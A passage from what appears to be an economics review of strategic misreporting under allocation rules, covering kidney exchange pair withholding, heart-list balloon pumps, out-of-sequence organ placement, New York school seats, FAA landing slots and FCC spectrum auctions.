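The calculation assumes that hospitals' pools resemble the registry's, which is an obvious weakness. The registry only had the pairs that hospitals chose to send, and those were harder to match than average. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with pairs from the hospitals that relied on the registry most, the loss came to 432 transplants a year. With pairs from the hospitals that relied on it least, the loss was 645. The conclusion holds in both cases, but the size of the loss depends a good deal on which pairs hospitals had in their pools.

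These figures all measure the losses from small pools, whatever made the pools small. A hospital that never got around to joining a clearinghouse counts the same as one that joined and hid its best pairs.

### Why a hospital might keep its pairs

The O kidneys are strong evidence against the idea that hospitals try to maximize transplants for everyone, and they fit strategic withholding much better. Among hospitals that used the National Kidney Registry, the larger ones did a smaller share of their exchanges through it. Withholding would produce this pattern, since a hospital with more pairs can find more matches among them.

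The incentive to match pairs internally does not explain why small hospitals were the least likely to join the registry. They can match very few pairs alone, so they should be the most eager to join. About 80 percent of hospitals doing 250 kidney transplants a year used the registry, compared with about 30 percent of those doing 50.

Fees and paperwork are a better explanation here. The registry charged about $10,000 a year plus about $4,000 per transplant, and a small hospital must spread the annual fee and staff time over few transplants. The National Kidney Registry's *Member Center Requirements* also give hospitals two business days to answer every request for a donor review. Hospitals must normally upload the final compatibility test four days before surgery and the donor's serology results six days before.

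These costs are tiny compared with the value of a transplant, which one analysis cited by Agarwal and colleagues estimates at $1.1 million. But most of that value goes to the patient, who lives longer and better, and to the insurer, which no longer pays for dialysis. The hospital receives $100,000 to $160,000 and spends much of it on the operation.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the effect with round numbers. If a transplant is worth $50,000 to the hospital and each submission costs it $10,000, a submission costs a fifth of the transplant's value to the hospital but less than a hundredth of its full value of $1.1 million.

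With these numbers, submitting both A–O pairs is worth 1.2 transplants to the hospital instead of 1.6. Even if the clearinghouse promised both patients a kidney, submitting would be worth only 1.6, and the hospital would still swap the pairs internally. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a hospital could keep its easy pairs just to save money and trouble, and its transplant records would look the same as those of a hospital that was gaming the match.

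*Navigating a Quandary in Kidney Exchange Programs*, a 2025 review, reports that US hospitals charge each other different amounts for evaluating donors and recovering kidneys, which has delayed transplants and held back exchange. Lentine, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Managing the Costs of Kidney Paired Donation*, surveyed US programs about how they pay for exchange. A summary of the survey describes varied approaches and gaps in the financial infrastructure.

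But outside exchanges do not always cost more overall. *Economic Evaluations of Kidney Paired Donation, ABO-Incompatible Kidney Transplantation, and Maintenance Dialysis* reports that at the Mayo Clinic, the first 30 days cost $124,660 for a local exchange and $109,769 for an external one. The costs had converged by the end of the first year. These are total costs at one institution, though, and a hospital may care more about which costs it can recover.

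Profit alone does not explain the records either. Of the five hospitals that did more than 300 kidney transplants a year, Jackson Memorial did not use the registry, UC Davis hardly used it, UCSF did between 50 and 60 percent of its exchanges there, and UCLA and Wisconsin did more than 75 percent. Yet hospitals of similar size presumably faced similar fees. Transplant coordinators at Cornell, which also used the registry heavily, said that a main reason for taking part was the importance of contributing to a national program. Some hospitals were also less sophisticated and matched their pairs by hand.

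### What the records cannot separate

Nobody recorded which pairs each hospital had, which is the main gap in the data. The records show the swaps that took place and, at one clearinghouse, the pairs hospitals submitted. They do not show whether a hospital looked for an internal match first and submitted only the pairs left over. Agarwal and colleagues say they could not test this.

Among the registry's transplant patients, 16 percent were so sensitized that they would react against more than 90 percent of donors, compared with 5 percent in internal swaps. We can't tell from this difference why hospitals keep pairs for themselves. They could be withholding easy pairs or saving on fees, but even a hospital with no selfish motive would send its most sensitized patients to the largest pool, because they are unlikely to find a donor anywhere else.

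Agarwal and colleagues offer one argument that poor rewards from the clearinghouse cannot explain all the lost transplants. They estimated how many transplants the registry would gain if it rewarded hospitals properly for good pairs. The data don't show how strongly hospitals would respond, so they tried a range of responses. Even if a 1 percent better reward brought in as much as 6 percent more pairs, the gain would be at most about 120 transplants a year, half of the lowest estimate of the total loss. The rest of the loss would have to come from costs, inattention and other reasons why hospitals undervalue exchange. The calculation is approximate and less reliable when the response is strong, so it supports a mixture of causes but doesn't show how much each contributes.

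A University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Barriers to Kidney Paired Donation* project is now studying why hospitals differ so widely in their use of exchange.

### US kidney exchange since 2014

Kidney exchange has grown a lot since these records end. In *Temporal trends in kidney paired donation in the United States*, Garg, Thiessen and colleagues found that it accounted for one in five living-donor kidney transplants in 2021. That is about 1,200 transplants, up from about 800 in 2014.

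The National Kidney Registry has grown faster. It facilitated 399 transplants in 2016 (7 percent of all US living-donor kidney transplants) and 1,439 in 2023 (23 percent), and it expected to reach about 30 percent in 2025 (National Kidney Registry, 2024). It also still handles many of the hardest cases, including the living-donor transplants of about half of the country's most highly sensitized patients, according to its *Outcomes Report* (2025).

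Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of the 62 percent for later years. The share has probably fallen, given how much the registry has grown, but it is unclear by how much. The registry counted 1,058 transplants in 2021, when there were roughly 1,200 exchange transplants nationally. The difference doesn't show how many internal swaps remain, because the registry's count includes direct donations within a single hospital and kidneys for patients on the waiting list.

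The incentives have changed too. By the time Agarwal and colleagues wrote, the registry had begun giving hospitals points for submitting easily matched patients and donors, though apparently not in proportion to their marginal product. The National Kidney Registry (2021) reported how many match offers these points had led to. The national pilot program has its own federal policy, and OPTN's *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy* notes that some of that policy's requirements apply to every exchange program.

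CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has started a payment experiment for kidney transplant hospitals to increase the number of transplants. It runs from July 2025 to June 2031. The experiment could make hospitals more willing to pay a clearinghouse's fees, but it may do little to make them share their easy-to-match pairs, because internal swaps also add to a hospital's number of transplants.

Some hospitals still run exchanges entirely on their own. In *Organizing an Internal Living Donor Kidney Chain* (Hoffman), a surgeon at the University of Nebraska Medical Center describes 26 internal exchanges and chains that gave 137 patients a kidney between February 2017 and February 2025. The longest chain had 12 donors and 12 recipients. Hoffman lists the advantages of keeping everything in one building: the hospital chooses the dates, the kidneys don't travel, and no chain has broken. The drawbacks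 Hoffman lists include fewer options for patients who are hard to match.

Most of these advantages concern convenience and medical care, which the models of withholding leave out. The program also doesn't look like the wasteful swaps of 2008 to 2014, since 65 percent of its recipients had type O blood, compared with 40 percent in the earlier internal swaps. Without the donors' blood types, it is impossible to say how many type O kidneys went to patients with other blood types, or how many more transplants the same donors could have made possible in a national pool.

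## Rule changes: how hospitals, schools and airlines altered their reports

Transplant records show what hospitals did with their patient-donor pairs but not why. A rule change can help reveal the reason. If a clearinghouse starts to reward a certain entry in a report, and that entry quickly becomes much more common while nothing else changes, some participants must be choosing their reports to suit the rule.

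Other things usually change around the same time as a rule. Doctors adopt new devices, software improves, and regulators often change several rules at once. A jump within months is therefore better evidence that the rule change affected the reports than a slow rise over years. The evidence is stronger still if the reports move back when the reward is removed.

### Balloon pumps and the heart waiting list

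Before October 18, 2018, the US list for donor hearts had three broad tiers, and most patients were in the top one. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* describes how the new policy was meant to identify the most urgent patients by the type and duration of their mechanical support.

One such device is the intra-aortic balloon pump, a balloon that doctors place in the body's main artery. It inflates and deflates in time with the heartbeat and takes over some of the heart's work. Patients on a balloon pump can qualify for the second of the six new tiers. Stable patients with a left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that people can live with at home, dropped to the fourth tier.

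Placing patients with a balloon pump in the higher tier makes sense if only very ill patients get one, but it also gives doctors a reason to choose a device partly for the priority it brings.

After the change, the share of heart recipients who had been on a balloon pump while they waited rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. Anagnostides and colleagues take these figures from a 2020 study by Huckaby and colleagues. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of how doctors keep patients alive until a transplant, the study covered transplants from 2013 to 2019, and 1,342 recipients, or 8.6 percent, had the pump. These totals imply that only about 1,400 of some 15,600 transplants came after the change, so the rise took months. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* finds the same pattern, a slight rise before the change and an abrupt jump after it.

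But these are shares of the people who received a heart, and a rule that favors balloon pump patients will raise their share even if no doctor treats anyone differently. A rough calculation suggests this effect is modest. About 73 percent of listed patients eventually get a heart. If balloon pump patients used to get hearts at that rate and all of them now get one, their share of recipients would rise from 7.0 to about 9.6 percent. Faster offers may raise it a bit more, because some patients who would once have waited long enough to need an implanted pump now get a heart while still on the balloon pump.

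The waiting list also suggests a change in treatment. Several groups of researchers found far fewer patients with implanted pumps on the list after 2018. If treatment had stayed the same, their number would be expected to rise, because patients with lower priority wait longer and accumulate on the list.

Doctors have medical reasons to choose the balloon pump. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* mentions that it is easy to use, and that doctors can insert it through an artery near the shoulder, so patients can walk and exercise while they wait. Earlier studies, though limited, had found it safe, but it carries risks, including bleeding and poor blood flow to the abdominal organs. The pump's advantages don't explain why so many doctors began choosing it in the same few months.

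The most telling cases are patients with restrictive, hypertrophic or congenital heart disease, whom balloon pumps don't generally help. In *Impact of the new heart allocation policy*, most of these patients were in tier 4 when they joined the list, but they tended to be in tier 2 by the time of their transplant. They seem to have moved up by getting balloon pumps, not through the exceptions that the policy offers for their diseases.

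This is hard to call simple cheating, though, because the new tiers relied on treatments that suit other heart diseases, so these patients risked a lower priority than their condition deserved. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician may see the extra device as a correction to an imperfect rule. A report that misstates the patient's need for a pump may still fairly reflect their need for a new heart.

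### When an unnecessary pump is worth it

Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer (2024), in *Rationing through Classification*, model this choice. A patient with a milder condition is slightly worse off with the treatment than without it, but the treatment improves the chance of an organ. Suppose that life with a new heart is worth 1 to the patient, waiting without a pump is worth 0.6, and waiting with one is worth 0.5 because of the risks. These numbers are made up. If the chance of a heart without the pump is 20 percent, the patient can expect

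0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

With the pump and a chance p of getting a heart, the patient can expect p + 0.5(1 − p), which is more than 0.68 when p exceeds 36 percent. The patient would therefore be put on the pump only if it gave them a large enough advantage in priority to raise p above that level.

Every patient who moves up this way pushes others down. An independent patient can ignore that, but a transplant center treats many patients and may only be pushing down its own. Centers with few rivals should therefore be less likely to overtreat. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer cite a 2018 study by Parker and colleagues that found this pattern among heart patients, with a statistical measure of overtreatment higher in regions with more competing centers. Regional differences in medical practice could explain some of this, but there is no obvious medical reason for a patient to need more treatment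 because another hospital is nearby.

Liver transplants provide a test of what happens when a priority rule is removed. Liver patients in intensive care used to get priority, but the rule was dropped in 2002 because of suspected abuse. Intensive care admissions among liver patients then fell by roughly half, according to a 2010 study by Snyder that Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer cite. New technology can explain why doctors start using a device, but it is a weaker explanation for such a sudden drop in intensive care admissions.

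### Kidneys that skip the list

The 55 US organ procurement organizations recover organs from deceased donors. For each organ, the national system ranks the compatible patients, and the organization is supposed to offer the organ to them in that order. If it skips ahead, the organ goes "out of sequence", and the organization enters a code explaining why it passed over each patient. It can therefore depart from the required order and also misreport its reasons.

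Placing kidneys out of sequence used to be rare. Anagnostides and colleagues write that the share placed this way rose from 2 percent in 2020 to 18 percent in 2023, citing a 2025 letter by Mohan and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The letter itself seems to give a lower figure for 2023, because the law firm Hooper Lundy summarizes it as 342 transplants in 2020 (2 percent) and 2,927 in 2023 (16 percent). *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* has almost identical counts and gives 2.3 and 15.8 percent.

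So 16 percent is the better figure for 2023 as a whole. In a proposed rule of January 2026, CMS gives nearly 20 percent, but that is the rate at the end of the year, from a study by Liyanage and colleagues. *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025), a letter by the head of the national network's working group on the problem, gives the 18 percent figure, but for 2024.

Shortly before the rise, in December 2020, CMS finalized new performance measures that sort the procurement organizations into three tiers. Organizations in the lowest tier can lose their territory. The measures reward organizations for recovering organs and getting them transplanted, whether or not the organs go to the right patients. CMS (2026) reports that the number of organizations in the lowest tier fell from 24 in 2021 to 10 in 2023.

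In March 2021, a new kidney policy replaced local territories with a circle of 250 miles around the donor's hospital. An organization now had to deal with many more transplant centers for each kidney. Placing a kidney took 2.2 hours longer, and the kidney spent 1.7 hours longer on ice. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* mentions both the performance measures and the new logistics as reasons for the rise, but the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

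*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* gives further causes that may not be strategic. Procurement organizations were recovering more organs from older or sicker donors, and transplant centers were turning down organs they had said they would accept. The organizations' association, AOPO, similarly defends the practice as a rescue pathway for organs that would otherwise go unused, and says that centers have reasons to avoid medically complicated ones.

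Organizations seem to use expedited placement for more than rescuing kidneys they couldn't place through the list. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that the median position at which they stopped following the list fell from 393 to 28. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that the expedited kidneys tended to be of lower quality, but 41 percent came from the better half of the standard quality index.

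Organizations also varied widely in how often they placed kidneys out of sequence. Between 2021 and 2023, three never did, while one did so with 43 percent of its kidneys. Five organizations accounted for 29 percent of the kidneys placed out of sequence but recovered only 14 percent of the country's kidneys. Local conditions differ, but all the organizations worked under the same federal measures and new allocation circles, so they must have had some choice.

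About 90 percent of these placements look like "open offers", in which the organization offers the kidney to a hospital instead of a patient and lets the hospital choose who gets it. In 68 percent of cases the hospital passed over its own highest-ranked patient. The national ranking then has very little effect on who gets the kidney, because the two organizations decide that between themselves.

It isn't clear that the practice rescued many kidneys. The share of recovered kidneys that went unused rose from 21 percent before the 2021 policy to 26 percent after it. But UNOS, the contractor that has long run the matching system, points out in its *CMS-3409-P Public Comment Response* (2026) that organizations were recovering more kidneys than centers wanted to transplant. Without the shortcuts, even more kidneys might have gone unused.

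### What happened when the government started counting

The fall in out-of-sequence placements is more informative than the rise, because fewer other things changed at the same time. In February 2025, the federal government ordered the transplant network to address these placements. At about the same time, a *New York Times* investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) and drawing on more than 500,000 transplants since 2004, found that organizations regularly ignored the list even for higher-quality organs. In August the government announced a public dashboard. HRSA, which oversees the network, also began producing compliance reports on all 55 organizations (HRSA, *A Year in Review*, 2026).

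Across all organs, the rate was 19 percent in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* puts it at 15.2 percent in June 2025. Anagnostides and colleagues give a figure of 9 percent for early 2026, which comes from a January 2026 *New York Times* article. According to the passage aritang quotes in *Good news for the weekend?*, the rate fell from nearly 20 percent in 2024 to about 9 percent "in recent months", so the figure describes late 2025 at least as much as 2026.

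HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* gives a median of 15.5 percent across the 55 organizations for the year to November 2025, with 18.5 percent for kidneys and 4.9 percent for hearts. This is consistent with a steep fall late in the year, though a median across organizations can differ from the national rate.

Skipping fell by half when the government paid closer attention, even though the 250-mile circles remained and kidneys could not be kept any longer than before. This suggests that at least half of the skipping had been avoidable. In April 2026, the network's board also concluded that more oversight seemed to have changed behavior (OPTN, 2026).

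However, the dashboard relies on codes that the organizations enter themselves. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* examined transplants from 2021 to 2023 and found that some organizations' coding hid part of the practice. An organization can lower its rate by following the list more often or by choosing other codes. The network had no agreed definition for measuring the practice until HRSA demanded one in the spring of 2025 (OPTN, 2025).

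OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* counts five codes as signs of skipping. One of them is "Other (specify)", and the network plans to require a documented justification each time an organization uses it. Randomized audits, which Anagnostides and colleagues recommend for heart devices, could also help check the codes. Until someone compares the codes with what happened, it is difficult to know how much of the fall from 20 to 9 percent reflects less skipping rather than changes in reporting.

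### Seats that New York's high schools kept back

The evidence from New York is older and more direct, but nobody quantified it. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth described the city's old system in *The New York City High School Match* (2005). More than 90,000 students a year applied to up to five programs each, and schools sent offers, waiting-list places and rejections over three rounds. Some students collected several offers while others got none. About 30,000 a year ended up in a school they had not listed.

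Many schools hid places from the central office and filled them later with students who were unhappy with their assignments. A city official explained at the time that a school with room for 100 new students might declare 40 seats and fill the other 60 on its own. Hospitals withhold in the same way when they keep their easy pairs. The school lost nothing, since it could always fill the seats afterwards, and it had more say over whom it took.

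Starting in the 2003–04 school year, the city used a form of deferred acceptance in which students could rank up to twelve programs and received a single offer. The number of students assigned to a school they had not chosen fell to about 3,000 in the first year.

The drop in unplaced students was a great success for the students, but it is fairly weak evidence about strategic reporting, because the longer lists and single offers would have reduced the number even if every school had kept hiding the same seats. In theory, a school can still gain by understating its capacity under deferred acceptance, so the new rule did not completely remove the incentive. The evidence for strategic withholding in New York comes from what officials said about the old system, not from a measured change in declared seats.

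### Cancelled flights and landing slots

Bad weather can halve the number of planes that can land at an airport in an hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then holds flights on the ground at their departure airports and gives each one a later landing slot. To do this well, it needs to know which flights the airlines will cancel.

Until the late 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration assigned landing slots according to the latest information from the airlines. An airline that reported a cancellation lost that flight's slot, so airlines learned to delay their reports. Suppose there are four slots, at 4:10, 4:20, 4:30 and 4:40, and four flights due shortly after 4:00 in this order: North 1, South 1, South 2 and North 2. North Airlines knows that its first flight has broken down.

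If North reports this, the FAA takes the flight off its list and every flight behind it moves up, so North 2 gets the 4:30 slot. If North keeps quiet until the FAA has assigned the slots, North 1 gets 4:10 and North 2 gets 4:40. North can then cancel the first flight and put the second in its place, since the rules let an airline swap its own flights. North 2 lands at 4:10, while the two South flights land ten minutes later than if North had been honest.

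An airline also lost out by reporting a delay. If it reported a 30-minute mechanical problem, its flight entered the queue half an hour further back and then received the weather delay as well.

The FAA and the airlines changed how slots are allocated in a program called collaborative decision making, which they began testing in January 1998 at San Francisco and Newark. Under the new rule, "ration by schedule", each airline gets slots according to the original timetable, regardless of any delays or cancellations it has since reported. North therefore holds the 4:10 slot from the start and doesn't lose it by truthfully reporting a delay or cancellation.

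| Arrival of North 2 | North reports the cancellation at once | North waits until the slots are out |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 4:30 | 4:10 |
| Ration by schedule | 4:10 | 4:10 |

The South flights no longer gain when North is honest, because North keeps the benefit of its own cancellation. But the FAA learns early that the 4:40 slot is free and can give it to a later flight.

Sometimes an airline has no other flight that can use the slot it gives up. If North 2 could not arrive before 4:25, the 4:10 slot would be no use to North. A second step, called compression, then moves the South flights up to 4:10 and 4:20 and gives North the 4:30 slot in return. North 2 lands at 4:30 instead of 4:40, so North gains by announcing the cancellation.

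*Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) reported that in the program's first years, the flight data reaching the FAA got better and compression shortened delays. But the airlines had also received new software and a new data link, which made it easier to send good information, so some of the improvement would probably have come without any change in the incentive.

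The fix is also incomplete. Schummer and Abizada showed in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (2017) that no rule can always make the most efficient use of the slots and also give airlines every reason to report honestly and cancel promptly. Ration by schedule avoids part of the problem because the FAA doesn't ask airlines how much each delay would cost them, so they can't exaggerate those costs.

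## Spectrum auction records: reduced demand, coded bids and withheld stations

Since 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned licenses to use radio frequencies, mostly to phone companies. In the early auctions, it published every bid and the bidder's name after each round. Kidney exchange has no comparable record, since nobody wrote down which patient-donor pairs each hospital had. But an auction record doesn't show what a license was worth to each firm, so researchers must infer whether a low bid was a misreport.

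The FCC used a simultaneous ascending auction, which offers all the licenses at once. In each round, firms can bid on any license, and a new bid must beat the highest so far by a minimum amount, typically 5 to 15 percent. Bidding stays open on every license until a round passes with no new bids, and the highest bidders then pay what they bid. An activity rule discourages firms from waiting to bid while they watch others. In the first stage of a 1996 auction, the FCC required each firm to be active on at least 80 percent of the licenses it was eligible for, measured by size, or lose some of its right to bid later.

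### How bidding for a second license raises the price of the first

Suppose two identical licenses are for sale. Firm A wants both and values each at 10. Firm B wants only one and values it at 7. B always bids on the cheaper license, so if A tries to win both, both prices rise to about 7. A then pays about 14 for licenses worth 20 to it. If A bids on only one license from the start, B takes the other and the auction ends with both prices near zero.

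| What A does | A's gain | B's gain | Seller's revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids for both licenses | 6 | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Bids for one license | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |

This tactic is called demand reduction. A raises its profit by 4 by understating its demand, the seller loses 14, and total value falls by 3 because B wins a license that is worth more to A. A benefits only if B values the license highly enough. If it were worth 3 to B, A's profit would be 14 if it bought both licenses and still only 10 if it understated its demand.

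A second-price auction for a single item doesn't have this problem, because a winner's own bid never affects what it pays. Vickrey's rule also works for several items if each winner pays for the bids it displaces. If A bid honestly under this rule, it would pay 7 for both licenses, because it displaces only B's bid, and it would gain 13. But in spectrum auctions, similar licenses tend to sell at similar prices, so a firm that competes for one more license usually pays more for all of them.

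*Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) analyzes sealed-bid auctions in which every winner pays the same price per unit. It assumes that each bidder values all units equally, up to some maximum quantity. The paper proves that an efficient equilibrium, in which the units go to the bidders who value them most, is possible only if all bidders have the same maximum, the supply is an exact multiple of that maximum, and the bidders' values meet a symmetry condition.

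Whether the supply is an exact multiple of the maximum each bidder can win matters because it affects who sets the price. With ten units and a maximum of five each, the two highest bidders take everything, and a bidder who wins nothing sets the price. With a maximum of four, a third bidder gets the last two units. That bidder's rejected bids for two more units set the price it pays, so it has a reason to lower them. The main exceptions to the theorem are bidders who want only one unit and goods that are worth the same to everyone.

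Even when an honest equilibrium exists, there can also be a much worse equilibrium. For example, suppose two bidders both want two units, with values drawn at random between 0 and 100. If each bids its true value for one unit and zero for the other, neither can do better by changing its bids. Each gets one unit and the seller gets nothing. The expected total value is 100, compared with 133 if the bidder with the higher value won both units.

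Ausubel and colleagues warn that their theorems don't directly cover spectrum auctions, where licenses differ and bidding takes place in rounds. They expect more demand reduction there, because firms can use early bids to propose how to divide the licenses. In experiments with sports cards, demand reduction shrank as the number of bidders grew, but it did not disappear. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) also reports less demand reduction when there were more bidders or more units.

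### Firms that cut back

In a 1994 FCC auction, the paging company PageNet cut its bidding from three large licenses to two, although a third was still worth more to it than the price. According to Ausubel and colleagues, PageNet reasoned that bidding for a third would raise the price of all the large licenses. This evidence is unusually direct because it includes the firm's reason.

Firms can also reduce their demand together. *Making More from Less* (Weber, 1997) uses the FCC's first broadband auction to show how they might coordinate this while prices are still low, even though the rules banned communication outside the auction. The clearest case is Germany's October 1999 auction of ten blocks of mobile phone spectrum. The two main bidders took five blocks each, and the auction lasted only two rounds, one to propose the split and one to accept it.

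Refusing to reduce demand can be expensive. In the German auction of August 2000, Deutsche Telekom could probably have ended the bidding after round 127 by asking for two blocks instead of three. It kept bidding for three for about 40 more rounds, then bought two anyway and paid roughly $2 billion extra. Three months later, Austria held an auction with nearly the same rules and firms. All but one of the bidders cut their demand at the first opportunity, and the auction ended after 14 rounds at prices only 15 percent above the starting level. The firms may have learned from Germany, as Ausubel and colleagues suggest, though they may also have wanted the licenses less by then.

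Demand reduction also makes bids a poor guide to what licenses are worth. Fox and Bajari (2013), in *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*, therefore estimated firms' values from which licenses each firm won. They assumed only that no two winners could have increased their combined value by trading one license for another, an assumption that can hold even when firms reduce demand or intimidate each other.

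### Threats in the last three digits

The FCC auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 offered 1,479 licenses, three in each of 493 numbered local markets. Firms could bid any whole number of dollars, so a firm bidding hundreds of thousands could put a market number in the last three digits of its bid at almost no cost.

Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe how USWest and McLeod outbid each other for several rounds over a license in Rochester, Minnesota. USWest then bid $313,378, a figure ending in Rochester's market number, 378, for a license in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder for 35 rounds. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back, $58,000 more than its earlier bid. When McLeod bid on Rochester once more, USWest bid $62,378 on another of McLeod's licenses, in Marshalltown. McLeod stopped bidding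 on Rochester, and USWest won it for $1,059,000.

Bidders could also make effective threats without a code. NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had led for more than 100 rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back at a higher price and let NorthCoast have Canton.

Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for this pattern. Their program flagged 559 bids. They checked these by hand and counted 37 bouts of retaliation. In 19 of them, the firm that made the threat soon won the license it wanted. The checking was partly subjective, and they stress that the evidence is circumstantial.

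Only six of the 153 bidders made such threats regularly, but these six won about 40 percent of the spectrum. On two of the three types of license, they paid an average of $2.52 per person living in the area, while everyone else paid $4.34. Part of this gap comes from Sprint, which made no threats and paid far more than the other firms. Excluding Sprint, the bidders outside the six paid an average of $3.58.

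After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimate that the six firms paid $3.06 and the rest paid $4.41, so the six paid 31 percent less. (They report 36 percent, apparently because they divide the difference by the average of the two prices.) The third type of license was reserved for smaller firms and drew more competition. Without these adjustments, both groups paid almost the same for it; with them, the six paid about 16 percent less.

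The licenses that firms won directly through threats sold for about $12 to $18 million less than expected, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz argue that this figure misses most of the harm, because a firm has to carry out a threat only when a rival resists. Fear of retaliation could have kept prices low on many other licenses. That is plausible, but the six firms may also have been better at bidding. The comparison adjusts for how many firms bid early in each market but can't adjust for skill.

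### Which behavior broke the rules, and what the FCC changed

A single firm can lawfully reduce its demand, since no rule requires it to bid for everything it wants. Firms were forbidden to discuss their bids with rivals outside the auction. Coded bids were harder to classify, because each was a valid bid that also carried a message. Cramton and Schwartz advised the US Justice Department on coded bids, and in 1998 the department sued three of the bidders. All three settled, so no court decided whether the codes were illegal.

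By the time of the lawsuits, the FCC had stopped letting firms choose the exact amount of a bid. Under "click-box bidding", a firm picks from a short menu of increases, initially nine, so it can't hide a market number in the last digits. This ended the codes but not retaliation like NorthCoast's. Even before this change, AT&T had used a code early in the 1996–97 auction and only uncoded threats afterwards.

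A bidder can retaliate only if it knows which licenses a rival wants, and Cramton and Schwartz (2000) argue in *Collusive Bidding* that publishing all bids makes signaling possible. Before a large auction in 2006, the FCC planned to keep winners and their bids secret until the bidding ended. Reuters objected to the plan as a news blackout, according to RCR Wireless. The advocacy group Public Knowledge supported its own concerns with a study of ten years of FCC auctions by Gregory Rose and Mark Lloyd, who concluded that established firms used signals to keep prices down.

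Hiding bidders' names makes it hard to threaten a particular rival, unless the rivals share an agent who bids for both. It does much less to prevent demand reduction. In the example with two licenses, A can reduce its demand without messaging B or knowing who B is. It only needs to expect that another bidder will pay more than 5 for a license, which a bidding program could learn from past prices.

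### Television stations that owners held back

In the incentive auction of 2016 and 2017, the FCC bought licenses from television stations, moved the remaining stations onto fewer channels and sold the freed spectrum to wireless carriers. It paid $10.1 billion for the licenses and raised $19.6 billion from the carriers.

The FCC started by offering stations high prices, which fell from round to round. A station could drop out at any time and stay on the air, and the FCC had to find it a channel. As more stations dropped out, the channels filled up. Once the FCC could no longer find room for a station still in the auction, that station's price stopped falling and the FCC bought its license at that price.

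This rule was strategyproof for an owner with one station, whose best plan was to stay in until the price fell to what the station was worth and then leave. Leaving earlier risked missing a good sale, and staying longer risked selling at a loss. Neither could raise the price the owner received, because a station's price stopped falling only when other stations took the channels it would have needed.

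An owner with two stations could use one to raise the price of the other. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three stations and room for only one on the air. Firm 1 owns stations worth 100 and 300, and firm 2 owns one worth 500. The price starts at 900.

| | Everyone bids honestly | Firm 1 holds back its 300 station |
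|---|---|---|
| Station that stays on the air | Firm 2's, worth 500 | Firm 1's, worth 300 |
| Price of each license sold | 500 | 900 |
| Total the government pays | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Firm 1's gain | 600 | 800 |
| Firm 2's gain | 0 | 400 |

If firm 1 holds back the 300 station at the start, that station takes the only channel, and the FCC has to buy the other two at the opening price. A separate owner would not hold back the 300 station, because that owner would give up a profit of 200 and others would get the benefit.

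To estimate how much this could have cost, Doraszelski and colleagues worked out what 1,670 stations were worth, using advertising revenue, industry accounts and past sales. They then simulated the auction for many sets of values, both with every station bidding honestly and with owners of more than one station in the same local market free to withhold some. For each set, they looked for all the outcomes in which no owner could gain by changing its choice.

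Withholding stations raised the simulated payments for the amount of spectrum the FCC finally bought by 13.5 percent, from $2.48 billion to $2.81 billion. For the larger amount the FCC had first aimed for, payments rose by 42.4 percent, from $15.8 billion to $22.5 billion. Owners needed to withhold only about 30 to 40 stations to have this effect. Owners with a single station bid honestly but gained almost as much in percentage terms. These figures come from the current version, published in March 2025; an earlier working paper by Doraszelski and colleagues gave 7.0 to 20.7 percent.

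The simulation predicts far lower payments than the $10.1 billion the FCC paid. A large part of the gap arises because the simulation enters every eligible station, while only about half took part. With the actual participants, the simulated payments rise to $4.76 billion, and withholding raises payments by 9.8 percent. The percentages are probably a better guide than the dollar amounts, but both describe owners' incentives rather than their actual behavior.

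The evidence that owners actually withheld stations is weaker. Three private equity firms bought 48 stations before the auction, sold 19 in it and sold another 26 soon afterwards at a loss. Doraszelski and colleagues argue that this fits withholding better than a plan to resell the stations to the FCC. However, in their simulation the three firms sell an average of 18.7 stations if everyone bids honestly and 18.5 if owners withhold some, so the number of sales can't distinguish honest bidding from withholding.

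A better clue is that 54 percent of independently owned stations took part in the auction, compared with 40 percent of stations whose owners had several. The FCC had expected independent owners to be more reluctant. But some large broadcasters had said early on that they weren't interested in selling, so strategy may not explain the whole difference.

Holding stations back was lawful because taking part in the auction was voluntary. The FCC had welcomed outside investors, hoping they would be more willing to sell. Its ownership rules limited how many stations a firm could have in one market, but they were meant to protect competition in advertising. They did not apply to low-power stations, which made up 33 of the 48 that the private equity firms bought. The auction hid rivals' bids and banned communication between stations, but an owner could hold back one of its own stations without knowing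 rivals' bids or communicating with them.

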